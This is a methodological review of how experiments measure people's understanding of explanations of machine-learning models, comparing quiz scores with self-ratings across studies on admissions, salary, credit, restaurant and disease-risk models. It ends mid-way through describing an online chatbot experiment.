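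Hiding the attributes' names made some participants trust the algorithm less, even though Cheng and colleagues had explained why they did it. One complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight" and that it was impossible to trust the algorithm fully without knowing what they were. Since every group saw the unnamed attributes, this shouldn't affect comparisons between groups, but it may have lowered trust in all of them. The method also doesn't test whether people revise their existing beliefs, which is an important part of learning about a real system. A participant who learns the effect of a meaningless label may still believe that grades count for more than they do.

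A control group that sees no explanation provides a baseline for questions about familiar factors. Cheng and colleagues' control group saw only a list of attributes but still answered 4.6 of the 12 quiz questions correctly on average, partly through luck and probably partly through common sense. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so intuitions should have been about equally good in each. Mindlin and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they object that Cheng and colleagues did not account for people's intuitions, and so cannot conclusively credit the explanations with the other groups' better scores. However, a control group can't show how much any one person learned.

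To find that out, researchers have to ask the same questions before and after the explanation. Mindlin and colleagues did this with prediction questions. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues did it with factors in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023). Their participants read about a patient and ticked the factors they expected an AI to use in predicting heart disease. They then saw the prediction with an explanation and ticked the factors again. The paper defines the change in mental model as the share of factors on which a person's two answers differ. This change was largest, at 0.42, for the SHAP explanation, but everyone saw that explanation first, when they presumably had the most to learn about the task. A large change isn't necessarily an improvement, because replacing a right answer with a wrong one also counts as a change.

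A drawback of asking twice is that people learn from the first round what to look for in the explanation, so they may study the chart more carefully. A control group that takes both tests would show how much people improve through practice alone, but not whether the first test made the explanation more effective.

Another remedy is to ask about factors whose effects contradict people's expectations, like asthma in the pneumonia model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such factors by training a bicycle-hire model on a small part of the available data. The model learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. They scored answers against the model's patterns, so participants who relied on common sense about cycling in the wind would get the question wrong. The researchers concede that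 they can't fully separate what participants learned about the model from what they already knew about bicycles, and they plan to refine the questions.

Surprising factors can also make an explanation harder to follow. Sivaprasad and colleagues used "even if" to mark factors that pointed away from the prediction, as when a patient was at high risk even if she did not smoke heavily. In the harder explanations, about half or more of the participants did not tick the factor that followed "even if". It is difficult to tell whether they rejected the surprising information or took the phrase to mean that the factor didn't matter.

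Baer and colleagues avoided prior beliefs altogether by using meaningless curves. This kept the experiment clean, but it also removed the knowledge people normally use to make sense of an explanation, such as what a loan applicant knows about her own debts.

### Recall and inference

Suppose the lender shows participants a chart that ranks the three factors by their typical effect, with open debts at the top. Participants can then answer a quiz question about the most important factor without working anything out. They can read the answer off the chart if it is still on the screen, or recall it if the researcher has taken the chart away.

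A question about a new applicant can require inference if the researcher chooses the applicant well. If a man earns 10,000 dollars more and has eight more debts than average, his income adds 2 points to his score and his debts take away 8, so debts counted most. A participant who has memorised the chart will get this right by repeating its top entry. But if a woman earns 20,000 dollars more than average and has one extra debt, her income adds 4 points and her debts take away 1, so the right answer is income and the memorised answer is wrong. To get both right, people need to combine how strongly each factor counts with how far the applicant is from average on it.

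People can answer questions about a new case without understanding the system if the case comes with its own explanation. Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested people on two applicants they had not seen before, after removing the chatbot that had helped some of them to learn. But participants still had an explanation of each new applicant's score, and those with a feature attribution could find the top two factors by reading it. They had to carry over from the learning phase an understanding of how to interpret such explanations, which the study set out to measure.

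Kruschel and colleagues also withdrew their chatbot before the quiz, so that scores would reflect what people had retained and not how well they could query it. This means the quiz also tests memory, which may have little to do with understanding. Mindlin and colleagues first tried out their study on 80 computer science students, using entirely numerical medical data. The students struggled to remember the thresholds and apply them to new patients, so the researchers switched to income data in which most factors were categories, such as occupation. If they had kept the medical data, low scores might have meant only that the thresholds were hard to memorise.

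### From answers to scores

A question's format determines how often a person would get it right by luck. With six factors, for example, there are 15 ways to choose two, so a person who picks a pair at random has a 1 in 15 chance of being right.

| Question | Possible answers | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six factors matters most? | 6 | 17% |
| Which two matter most, in any order? | 15 | 6.7% |
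| Which three matter most, in any order? | 20 | 5% |
| What is the order of all six? | 720 | 0.1% |
| Does raising this factor raise the output, lower it or make no difference? | 3 | 33% |
| Is this statement true or false? | 2 | 50% |

These figures assume that an answer is either right or wrong. If the researcher instead gives half a mark for each correct member of the pair, a guesser will get a third of the marks on average. All-or-nothing marking keeps the guesser's score low, but it gives little credit for partial knowledge. Someone who knows the top factor and guesses the second from the remaining five will get the full pair right only one time in five.

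A standard correction makes scores from different formats easier to compare. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, each with k options. Her expected score is p = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Kruschel and colleagues' 42 participants answered eight five-option questions about how the bicycle model behaves and averaged 0.48, which corrects to (0.48 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.35. On another eight questions, with six options each, about where the model makes its worst errors, they averaged 0.33, which corrects to about 0.20. Both results are above chance, but the corrected scores suggest that people knew the answers to only about a third of the first set and a fifth of the second.

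The correction assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random among all the options, but people with prior beliefs choose what they expect to be true. If everyone expects strong wind to reduce demand and the model predicts that it increases demand, nobody will guess correctly, and the corrected score will be negative. On an easy question, common sense raises the score, and the correction leaves most of that gain in place. The correction therefore can't replace the remedies for prior belief.

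When people tick every factor they think the system uses, researchers need a different kind of score. Sivaprasad and colleagues defined the "error in understanding" as

error = (number of factors on which the participant and the key disagree) / (total number of factors)

Suppose a model uses four of ten factors, and a participant ticks three of those four along with one that the model ignores. She is wrong about two of the ten factors, so her error is 0.2. In the experiment, which had 49 participants after one exclusion, the average error ranged from 0.07 for a simple explanation of one patient's prediction to 0.30 for a complicated explanation of a whole model. In many of the mistakes, people ticked the wrong one of several similar cholesterol measurements.

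The measure is easy to compute, but comparisons between explanations need care. A participant who ticks nothing gets an error of 0.4 in the ten-factor example, but would get only 0.1 if the model used a single factor. Sivaprasad and colleagues' key for a single patient listed the factors on that patient's path through a decision tree, while the key for a whole model listed every factor in the tree, so some of the rise in error may come from the longer key. The key for the SHAP explanation counted only factors with positive values, so anyone who ticked a factor that had lowered the patient's risk lost credit for naming a real influence. The researchers point out that the measure ignores relative importance, because each factor is either ticked or not. A participant could believe that a minor factor decides nearly everything and still have an error of zero.

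All these scores treat every question as equally hard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person. Mindlin and colleagues used the simplest version, which has one parameter per question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance rises to 73%. The researchers chose this method because they could not tell in advance which prediction questions would be hard, and it lets them estimate the difficulties from the answers after the experiment.

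The method's advantage over raw scores depends on who answers which questions. If one participant gets harder cases than another, raw scores put her at a disadvantage, which the model can correct. But if two people answer the same questions and get the same number right, the one-parameter model gives them the same ability, even if one got the hardest questions right and the other the easiest. It therefore ranks people who take the same test in the same order as their raw scores. Mindlin and colleagues compared their groups with a statistical test that uses only this ranking, so raw scores would have led to much the same conclusion if everyone answered the same cases. The one-parameter model also doesn't account for guessing, although a person who guesses whether somebody earns more or less than 50,000 dollars will be right about half the time. More elaborate versions include a guessing parameter,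 but they need more data.

### Payment, attention and length

Most of these studies recruit people online and pay them a fixed fee, which rewards finishing quickly. Cheng and colleagues paid $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 based on the number of correct quiz answers. Mindlin and colleagues offered extra money to the top 10% in the final test, which may do little to motivate people who don't expect to rank that high. In the bicycle study, the bonus of up to £8 depended on how accurately people predicted demand, not on the quiz about the model. Participants had a financial reason to learn whatever improved their predictions, and might reasonably have ignored parts of the model that didn't help.

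Attention checks remove people who aren't reading the questions. Cheng and colleagues included the instruction "Please choose 'disagree' for this question", and dropped the three of 202 people who didn't follow it. In their 2023 study, Xuan and colleagues asked which of four pieces of information a user had given to the model, with the answer visible on the same page. Neither check requires people to remember or understand an explanation. A check that did would remove some of the people the explanation had failed to help, making the explanation look better than it was.

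The "Work Life Balance" variable carries this risk. Mindlin and colleagues excluded participants who justified their final answers with it, on the grounds that they had not been paying attention, but some may have paid attention and misunderstood. This and other filters, such as a minimum completion time, reduced the sample from 200 people to 107. If one way of presenting explanations confused more people than the other, excluding them would make that presentation look better than it was. Baer and colleagues ran their comprehension check before assigning people to groups, so excluding those who failed could not distort the comparison.

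A longer quiz gives a more reliable score but tires people out. Xuan and colleagues ran pilot studies for their 2023 experiment partly to find how many questions people could answer without fatigue, and settled on two for each of four explanations. Cheng and colleagues asked only three questions about unnamed attributes, each with three possible answers, so someone who guesses gets at least two right about a quarter of the time. The bicycle study had eight questions with five options each, so someone who guesses gets at least half right about 6% of the time.

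Group averages vary much less than individual scores. If 40 people, roughly the size of Cheng and colleagues' groups, guessed on all three questions, their average would fall between about 0.75 and 1.25 correct answers 19 times out of 20. A quiz this short can therefore show that one explanation works better than another, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular loan officer understands the system well enough to use it.

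## Experiments that gave people both a quiz and a rating scale

If ratings and quiz scores rank explanations in the same order, researchers could skip the quiz. Cheng and colleagues collected both ratings and quiz scores in the admissions experiment described earlier. They invented 100 applicants to match the published statistics of a public university, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. Their algorithm was a linear model that learned its weights from those labels.

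### Interactive displays and visible weights

The researchers built four displays of this model. In the two "white-box" displays, a coloured bar showed how an applicant's weighted attributes added up and where the boundaries between the four decisions lay. The two "black-box" displays gave only the applicant's details and the decision. Each kind had an interactive version, in which participants could change any attribute and see what happened to the decision, and a static version, in which they could only browse. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The researchers randomly assigned 199 people to the five groups, gave them the 12-question quiz, and asked them to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7.

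| Display | Average correct answers (of 12) | Average self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 |

The researchers report that interactive displays, which let people experiment with the model, added about 2.1 correct answers on the quiz and 0.5 points on the rating scale. Showing the model's inner workings added about 1.1 correct answers but did not raise ratings significantly, meaning the small difference could easily be due to chance. These figures come from a regression whose baseline pools the control group with the static black-box group, so they overstate the differences between the displays. Based on the averages in the table, interactivity added about 1.6 correct answers and 0.4 rating points, while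 showing the inner workings added about 0.7 correct answers and almost nothing to the ratings.

Cheng and colleagues also write that all four displays significantly improved quiz scores compared with the control group, but their results don't support this for the static black-box display. People who used it got an average of 0.55 more questions right than the control group, a gap that chance would often produce between groups of about 40.

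Part of the gain from interactivity may have little to do with understanding. The control group spent 4.8 minutes on the display and quiz, while the interactive white-box group spent nearly 12, so some of the gain could come from extra effort. The researchers also describe participants as "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the displays stayed open during the quiz, people with an interactive one could have entered the profile from a question and read off the decision without understanding how the system made it.

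Later papers tend to focus on the result for visible workings because it suggests that people can learn something without noticing. Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The bar chart reveals how complicated the model is, so people may underestimate how well they understand it. Or the chart may take so much mental effort to read that it lowers their confidence. Both are plausible, but the experiment measured neither perceived complexity nor effort.

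It is also possible that ratings rose as much as quiz scores did and that the experiment was too small to detect it reliably. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the quiz gain from visible workings at about a third of a standard deviation. The estimated gain in ratings is close to zero, but its margin of error extends to about 0.4 points, also about a third of a standard deviation.

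Participants' backgrounds provide clearer evidence that quiz scores and ratings diverge. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right than people without one, but did not rate their understanding any higher. Those who described themselves as more technically literate gave higher ratings without scoring higher on the quiz. Degrees were not assigned at random, so these comparisons don't show what caused the differences. They do suggest that a researcher who used ratings to identify the people who understood the algorithm would often have chosen the wrong ones.

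Only three of the 12 questions isolated the influence of a single factor, and these used the unnamed attributes. Another four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, and five asked for predictions. The paper reports only the total score, so the whole gain from visible workings could have come from the three factor questions, which would mean people learned a lot about the weights from the bar chart. The gain could also have been spread evenly over the 12, in which case the chart added less than a fifth of a correct answer on those three.

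### A battery of nine questions

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared types of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they already knew more about the first task. A control group saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each factor across all cases, the contribution of each factor to the case at hand, similar past cases, or counterfactuals. In each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final choice. An exit survey included both the quiz and the self-ratings.

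Later papers summarise the results slightly differently. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) reports that local explanations improved quiz scores while global ones improved self-ratings, and that task difficulty changed how much explanations helped. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the higher quiz scores to counterfactuals and visualisations of feature importance. The two summaries are consistent if the visualisations in the second paper are the ones for individual cases.

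On the first account, a company that tested explanations with a quiz would have chosen a local one, while a company that asked people how well they understood would have chosen a global one. This disagreement is more serious than the one over the admissions model, where no display did better on one measure and worse on the other.

An extended version from 2022, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments and adds a more complex model. It judges explanations by whether they improve understanding, help people notice when the model is uncertain, and lead them to trust it to the right degree. On the task that people knew little about, many explanations did none of these. On the more familiar task, showing each factor's contribution to a case met more of the three goals than other explanations, even with the complex model. This is presumably because people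 already have some idea of why defendants reoffend and can relate a factor's contribution to it, which they can't do with a subject they have never thought about, such as spruce.

Papantonis and Belle adapted the quiz for an experiment of their own and printed all nine questions. They used American census records from 1994 and asked 112 people to predict whether a person earned more than 100,000 dollars a year, a threshold they had adjusted for inflation. Their model was a large set of decision trees that used eight factors, including age, occupation and marital status. They assigned participants to one of four groups:

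- The first group saw only the model's predictions.
- The second also saw how confident the model was in each prediction.
- The third saw all of this, along with how often the model was right when it gave each answer.
- The fourth saw everything the third group saw, and two SHAP charts, one for the case and one for the model as a whole.

After 12 practice cases and 16 main ones, everyone took the quiz. The table compares the fourth group's scores with the first group's.

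| Question | Number | Options | Chance level | Gain with explanations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which factor has the greatest influence in general, and which has the least? | 2 | 8 | 12.5% | +48 |
| Which factor had the greatest influence for this person? | 1 | 8 | 12.5% | +64 |
| Which of these changes would alter the prediction? | 2 | 4 | 25% | +45 |
| What will the model predict for this person? | 2 | 2 | 50% | +25 |
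| Is this prediction correct? | 2 | 2 | 50% | −2 |

The second and third groups did no better than the first on any type of question, so knowing how confident the model was did not measurably improve people's understanding of how it worked.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

People who saw the charts got about three more of the nine questions right. The charts raised scores by 54 percentage points on the three factor questions and by 23 points on the other six, so more than half of the gain came from the factor questions. A researcher who asked only the factor questions would therefore find more than twice the benefit found by one who asked only the other six.

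Some of this difference comes from the number of answer options. Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, so even learning everything can add only 50 points. After the correction for guessing, the gains are 55 points for the global questions, about 73 for the local one, 60 for the counterfactual ones and 50 for the predictions, which are much closer together than the raw gains. The correction is less reliable for the local question, because people without charts clearly did not answer it at random. Still, it suggests that the charts also taught people a good deal about what the model would do, and that eight-option questions made the learning easier to see.

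Papantonis and Belle find it interesting that the charts helped with the counterfactual questions, since they showed only how the factors had affected predictions in actual cases. Participants had to work out for themselves whether changing a man's age from 43 to 25 would flip the prediction. The result partly addresses the worry that factor charts teach people only to read factor charts.

Even after the correction, explanations produced no gain on the last pair of questions. In one of them, the model predicts that a 41-year-old woman with a doctorate earns less than 100,000 dollars, and the participant has to say whether the prediction is right. The researchers attribute the lack of gain to practice, since everyone had spent the main part of the experiment doing much the same thing. A simpler reason to expect little gain is that the question tests knowledge of the world at least as much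 as knowledge of the model. Someone could know exactly how the model reached its answer without knowing what the woman really earned, which determines whether the prediction is right.

SHAP charts would have looked useless if the quiz had included only these questions, and excellent if it had included only factor questions, which don't test whether people can do more than name factors. Papantonis and Belle avoid both problems by reporting results for each type separately, which takes little extra work once a researcher has written the questions.

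### What one question can bear

The local factor question described a married 54-year-old white man with a community college education who worked 50 hours a week in sales for a private employer. Participants had to say which of the eight factors had most influenced the model's prediction for him. Among those who had seen the charts, 64.3% chose correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did.

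The three groups that scored zero had about 84 members in total. If they had all picked a factor at random, about ten would have been right, and the chance of none being right would have been less than 1 in 50,000. They must therefore have chosen based on some idea of what determines a salesman's income, perhaps his occupation or education, and the model must have relied most on something else.

That makes the question a good test of whether an explanation can overcome a mistaken expectation, much like the wind question in the bicycle study. The charts corrected the expectation for about two thirds of the people who saw them. If the researchers used new profiles in the quiz, these people had not seen this man's chart before and had to apply what they had learned from the others.

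But the 64-point gap depends heavily on the choice of this man. If the researchers had picked somebody for whom education mattered most, many people without charts might have answered correctly, and the gap could have shrunk to almost nothing with no change in the charts or in what people learned from them. The published confidence interval of 46 to 82 points accounts only for chance variation in which people took part. It doesn't account for variation between cases, which can't be estimated from a single case. The result is good evidence that SHAP charts can help people identify a factor they would otherwise miss, but poor evidence of how much the charts improve people's grasp of local importance in general.

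Papantonis and Belle argue that people could not have answered from memory, because local importance changes from person to person. But if the most important factor for the salesman was also the most important overall, anyone who remembered the longest bar on the global chart would have answered correctly. A second case with a different top factor would have shown whether people were relying on memory.

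Two features of the design may also have raised the explanation group's average score. Only that group had to pass a short test on reading the charts to be included in the sample, which probably removed some of its low scorers. And if the answer key came from SHAP, as the charts did, it favoured the people who had seen the charts.

Neither problem is likely to explain the whole result, because the gaps are so large. Both problems matter more for the two questions that asked people to predict the model's output, where the gain was half a correct answer and the confidence interval began at 0.07. A modest initial difference between the groups could account for that gain.

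### Ratings and the choice of comparison group

After each of the 16 main cases, participants in the salary experiment rated the statement "I understand the model's decision making process" from 1 to 7. The explanation group's ratings were 5.6% higher than those of the group that saw only predictions, but the difference was not significant. This looks very different from the quiz results, where the explanation group could answer questions that the other group could not.

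However, the explanation group's ratings were about 8% higher than those of each group that saw the model's confidence without charts, and both differences were significant. From this, Papantonis and Belle conclude that explanations improved self-reported understanding as well as quiz scores.

The right comparison depends on what a researcher wants to know. The explanation group saw everything the third group saw, plus the charts, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the charts. Here the quiz and the ratings agree. Comparing the explanation group with the first group tests the charts and confidence figures together, and only the quiz shows a clear gain. The same experiment can therefore serve as an example of agreement or disagreement between the two measures. The estimates, 5.6% and about 8%, are not far apart, and with about 28 people in each group, the fact that only one was statistically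 significant should not carry much weight.

Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who see only predictions assume the model reasons as they do, and so feel that they understand it. They think that seeing confidence figures reminds people that the model may be wrong, which makes them more cautious about their own understanding. If so, the figures lowered ratings without lowering understanding, because all three groups without charts did about equally badly in the quiz. But those groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so there is only weak evidence for this.

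The ratings also varied from case to case. They were 4.6% higher when the model was confident in its prediction and 3.2% higher for cases chosen to make participants confident in their own predictions. Both effects were significant, and the first was nearly as large as the difference between seeing the charts and seeing only predictions. Participants' knowledge of the model can't have risen and fallen with each new profile. Their ratings may still have been reasonable, because they could have taken the statement to be about the current prediction, whereas most of the quiz was about the model's behaviour on people they had not yet seen.

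### Later experiments

Quiz scores and ratings agreed when people could manipulate the admissions model and when researchers added SHAP charts to information people already had. They disagreed on the effects of showing the model's weights and of local and global explanations. In most of these disagreements, one measure rose while the other showed no clear change, so some might disappear with larger samples. Recent studies that used both kinds of measure offer a way to check this.

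Waterschoot and colleagues reused the most, applying three of the five question types, along with two rating statements from Wang and Yin, to a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. Each of their 271 participants saw recommendations based on one of three rules. The system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3. Some participants also read a sentence that explained the choice, and some saw a bar chart as well.

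Neither kind of explanation significantly changed quiz scores or ratings, so the two measures agree. But the quiz contained no factor questions, where the salary experiment had found the largest gains, and the system had no learned weights for people to discover. Participants without an explanation could already see every friend's rating and the restaurants the system had chosen before. They answered 73% of the prediction questions and 82% of the error questions correctly, which left limited room for improvement. Explanations also did not help on the counterfactual questions, where all groups scored between 52% and 54% and had plenty of room to improve.

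The choice of rule affected both quiz scores and self-ratings. People who saw the third rule, which counts ratings above 3, scored significantly lower on the quiz than those who saw the second, and gave significantly lower self-ratings than those who saw the first. A designer who wanted the most understandable rule could reject the third on either measure, but the choice between the other two might depend on which measure they used.

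People in the restaurant experiment rated their understanding before and after the quiz, and their ratings were lower afterward. This makes it risky to compare average ratings across studies. In the salary experiment, people rated themselves before the quiz, while the main analysis of the restaurant experiment uses the ratings from after it. Comparing groups within the same study is safer, provided the quiz discourages them all about equally.

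Factor charts don't always help people on quizzes either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single changed value, and counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the last significantly improved people's understanding of the model, whereas SHAP charts produced large gains in the salary experiment. One possible reason is that importance scores alone show how much a factor matters but not where the decision changes, which a range does show.

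A further experiment put a factor question at the centre of its quiz. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's advice. Four of the five groups could explore explanations, through a dashboard, through one of two scripted chatbots, or through an assistant built on a large language model. The researchers compared each person's top three factors with SHAP's ranking of all eleven. They gave the highest-ranked factor a value of 11, the next 10, and so on down to 1, and scored people with a measure called nDCG:

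score = (v₁ + v₂/log₂3 + v₃/log₂4) / (the same sum for the best three factors)

Here v₁ is the value of the factor that the person put first. Someone who names SHAP's top three in order scores 1. Naming the same three in reverse order still scores about 0.95, so the score depends far more on which factors people choose than on their order. Even the three least important factors score at least 0.17. Three factors picked at random have an average value of 6, which gives a score of about 0.59, so a score of 0.6 would mean almost no knowledge of the AI.

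People who used the language-model assistant had significantly lower factor scores than those in the other three explanation groups, even though they spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. It is harder to tell whether they noticed, because the main test of self-rated understanding left them out, though theirs was the only group whose factor scores stood out. That test compared the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots and found no significant differences. The system also asked people which three factors had guided their first decision on each application. If the factor score was based on those answers, it may partly measure whether people judge loans the way the AI does.

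Other studies used both measures but don't yet allow a comparison. Kruschel and colleagues surveyed participants on trust, satisfaction and mental effort after the bicycle quiz, but have so far reported only the objective results. Xuan and colleagues followed their credit quiz with ratings of whether the explanation was "easy to understand" and "sufficiently detailed". These are ratings of the explanation, and a person could reasonably find a chart easy to read while admitting she doesn't know how the system works.

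Among recent studies, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) found the sharpest disagreement between quiz answers and ratings. It showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a second version that added one of three things: the important factors, counterfactuals, or the general criteria behind the ranking. For each version, the managers judged five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", and rated the dashboard on five scales, which covered qualities including comprehensibility, trustworthiness and usefulness.

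All three additions raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but mostly did not raise quiz scores. Among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, the average number of correct answers fell from 2.93 to 2.36 when they saw counterfactuals, while their ratings of the dashboard rose slightly. Neither change is firm evidence by itself, because the rise in ratings was not significant for this subgroup, and the fall in scores was one of several comparisons, any of which might have reached significance by chance.

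Showing the important factors was the only addition that raised scores, and only for managers who rated their knowledge of AI as high, who went from 1.98 correct answers to 3.35. Kalff and Simbeck call this result astonishing, because the same managers had done worse than every other group on the original dashboard. A group that starts unusually low by chance will tend to improve on a second attempt whatever it is shown. Every manager also saw the original dashboard first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second try.

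## When people read more into an explanation than it says

In the example of the three-factor lender, income contributed most to the successful applicant's score. If he sees this on a chart and says that income counted most in his case, he has read the chart correctly. But he may wrongly conclude that income counts most for every applicant, when open debts have the largest typical effect. A quiz that asks only about his own score would not reveal this misunderstanding of the system.

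A careless quiz can give people credit for reading too much into an explanation. Suppose a researcher shows people the chart for one applicant and then asks which factor matters most overall. Nobody can work that out from a single applicant's chart. But people who assume that all applicants are alike will name the factor with the longest bar, and they will be right whenever that factor also matters most overall. To catch this mistake, a researcher can ask an out-of-scope question, which the explanation cannot answer, and include "cannot tell" as the correct option.

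### From one case to every case

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, describe how the mistake can arise with car insurance. A customer who sees how much her car added to her premium may think it would add the same amount for everybody, or that any other car would have added the same amount to hers. Bove and colleagues recommend telling people that the figures apply only to their own case. In their experiment with 80 people, background information designed to give this kind of guidance significantly raised satisfaction, but the gain in objective understanding fell just short of statistical significance. The information also covered the insurance business and outside events such as the pandemic, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a warning.

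Seeing more cases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to learn how a model behaved in general by exploring a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to its SHAP value. Participants could also load more requests or invent their own. They then answered eight prediction questions. The 40 people who worked with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and the 107 who worked alone online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After the correction for guessing, this amounts to knowing about 16% and 13% of the answers.

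Chromik and colleagues had expected people to overrate their understanding, a tendency known as the illusion of explanatory depth, partly because SHAP values hide interactions between factors. Their model was a random forest, in which a factor can matter a lot for one borrower and very little for another. Some of the 20 undergraduates in a study for *CoAX* made the related mistake of looking for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignoring the factors' values, although a factor's importance in a given case depends on its value.

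### Claims that an explanation leaves open

*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring comprehension, confidence and contentment. Confidence is how certain people are that they have understood an explanation, and contentment is how reliable and informative they find it. Comprehension includes knowing what information the explanation offers and what it lacks. People can therefore fail by misreading what is there or by not noticing that something is missing, and ordinary quiz questions detect only the misreading.

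The proposal contained no data, but Xuan and colleagues used much the same measures in their 2023 study of 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of a model that predicted disease risk, each for a different disease and patient so that people could not carry over what they had learned. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one claim that it settled and one that it left open.

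| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on answerable claims | Correct on out-of-scope claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one patient's result changes as two factors vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each factor overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse one patient's result | 53% | 39% |
| Model itself | The equation or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

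The paper reports the 39% for counterfactuals, and its regression coefficients imply the approximate figures for the other three. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so people did worse than chance on most of the out-of-scope claims. For instance, after seeing the importance chart, they judged whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, although the chart showed only the size of each factor's influence and not its direction.

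People who did well on the answerable claims did not do significantly better on the out-of-scope ones, so there is no sign that they are less likely to over-read explanations. With only four claims of each kind per person, though, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

On the answerable claims, participants who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. On the out-of-scope claims, those who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. This reversal was significant for the importance chart and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. The answer options may explain some of it, because people may choose "cannot infer" when they feel unsure and therefore also report low confidence.

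Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. Their evidence depends heavily on counterfactuals, which people found fairly hard and misread least. Participants rated the model itself by far the hardest to understand, 2.3 points below the decision surface on a seven-point scale, but they were only slightly better at recognising its limits. The claims also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting than others.

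A more basic objection to the scoring is that a participant who ticked "true" could have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the chart showed it. A higher BMI does raise the risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned this. The instructions asked people to rely on the explanation, but some may have just said what they believed. Researchers could run the model to check which of the unsupported answers were true of it. That would separate people who drew a false conclusion about the model from those who held a true belief for a bad reason.

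### How people fill the gaps

Xuan and colleagues began their 2026 study of how such misreadings arise by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews used the same six-factor credit model as the earlier quiz. An applicant called Alex had a score of 31 and needed 50. The interviewees saw three explanations of his score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

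After each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions: which three factors had affected Alex's score most, whether a factor's current value had helped or hurt him, whether raising a factor would raise his score, and what he could change to reach 50. No explanation gave enough information to answer all four.

All nine participants used the SHAP chart correctly to rank the factors and to say which had helped or hurt. But four also used it to predict what would happen if a factor changed. One said that three factors had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

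The lender's formula shows why this doesn't follow. If a man earns 10,000 dollars less than average and has two more debts than average, each of these takes 2 points off his score. The two bars on his chart look identical, but to improve his score he would have to raise his income and reduce his debts. Most people know without a chart that having fewer debts helps. They are less likely to know which direction helps for a factor such as the number of loans a person has held in the past, which was one of the six in Alex's case.

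Seven interviewees assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones. When shown the curves, all nine judged a factor's importance by the slope or shape of its curve. A steep curve shows that changing a factor would make a large difference, but not that its present value has made one. For example, the debts curve for the lender's successful applicant would slope downward, although his debts contributed nothing to his score. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

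Giving people more information did not reliably correct these errors. When the researchers showed all three explanations together, interviewees tended to rely on a favourite and ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already thought. One person who had ranked the factors from the curves saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree and took this as proof that curves can rank factors. The researchers then tried a chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation for each question. One interviewee asked about the model in general, got a ranking that differed from the one on Alex's chart, and found the difference "very confusing".

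Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", borrowing a software engineering term for simplifications that people can use correctly only if they know some of the hidden details. Their interviews show that people can make these errors even while reasoning carefully, but nine interviews are too few to establish how common the errors are.

### Chatbots that point out the limits

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw curves. Within each half, people were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and said why. The third had a chatbot that did the same and then supplied a second explanation that could answer the question.

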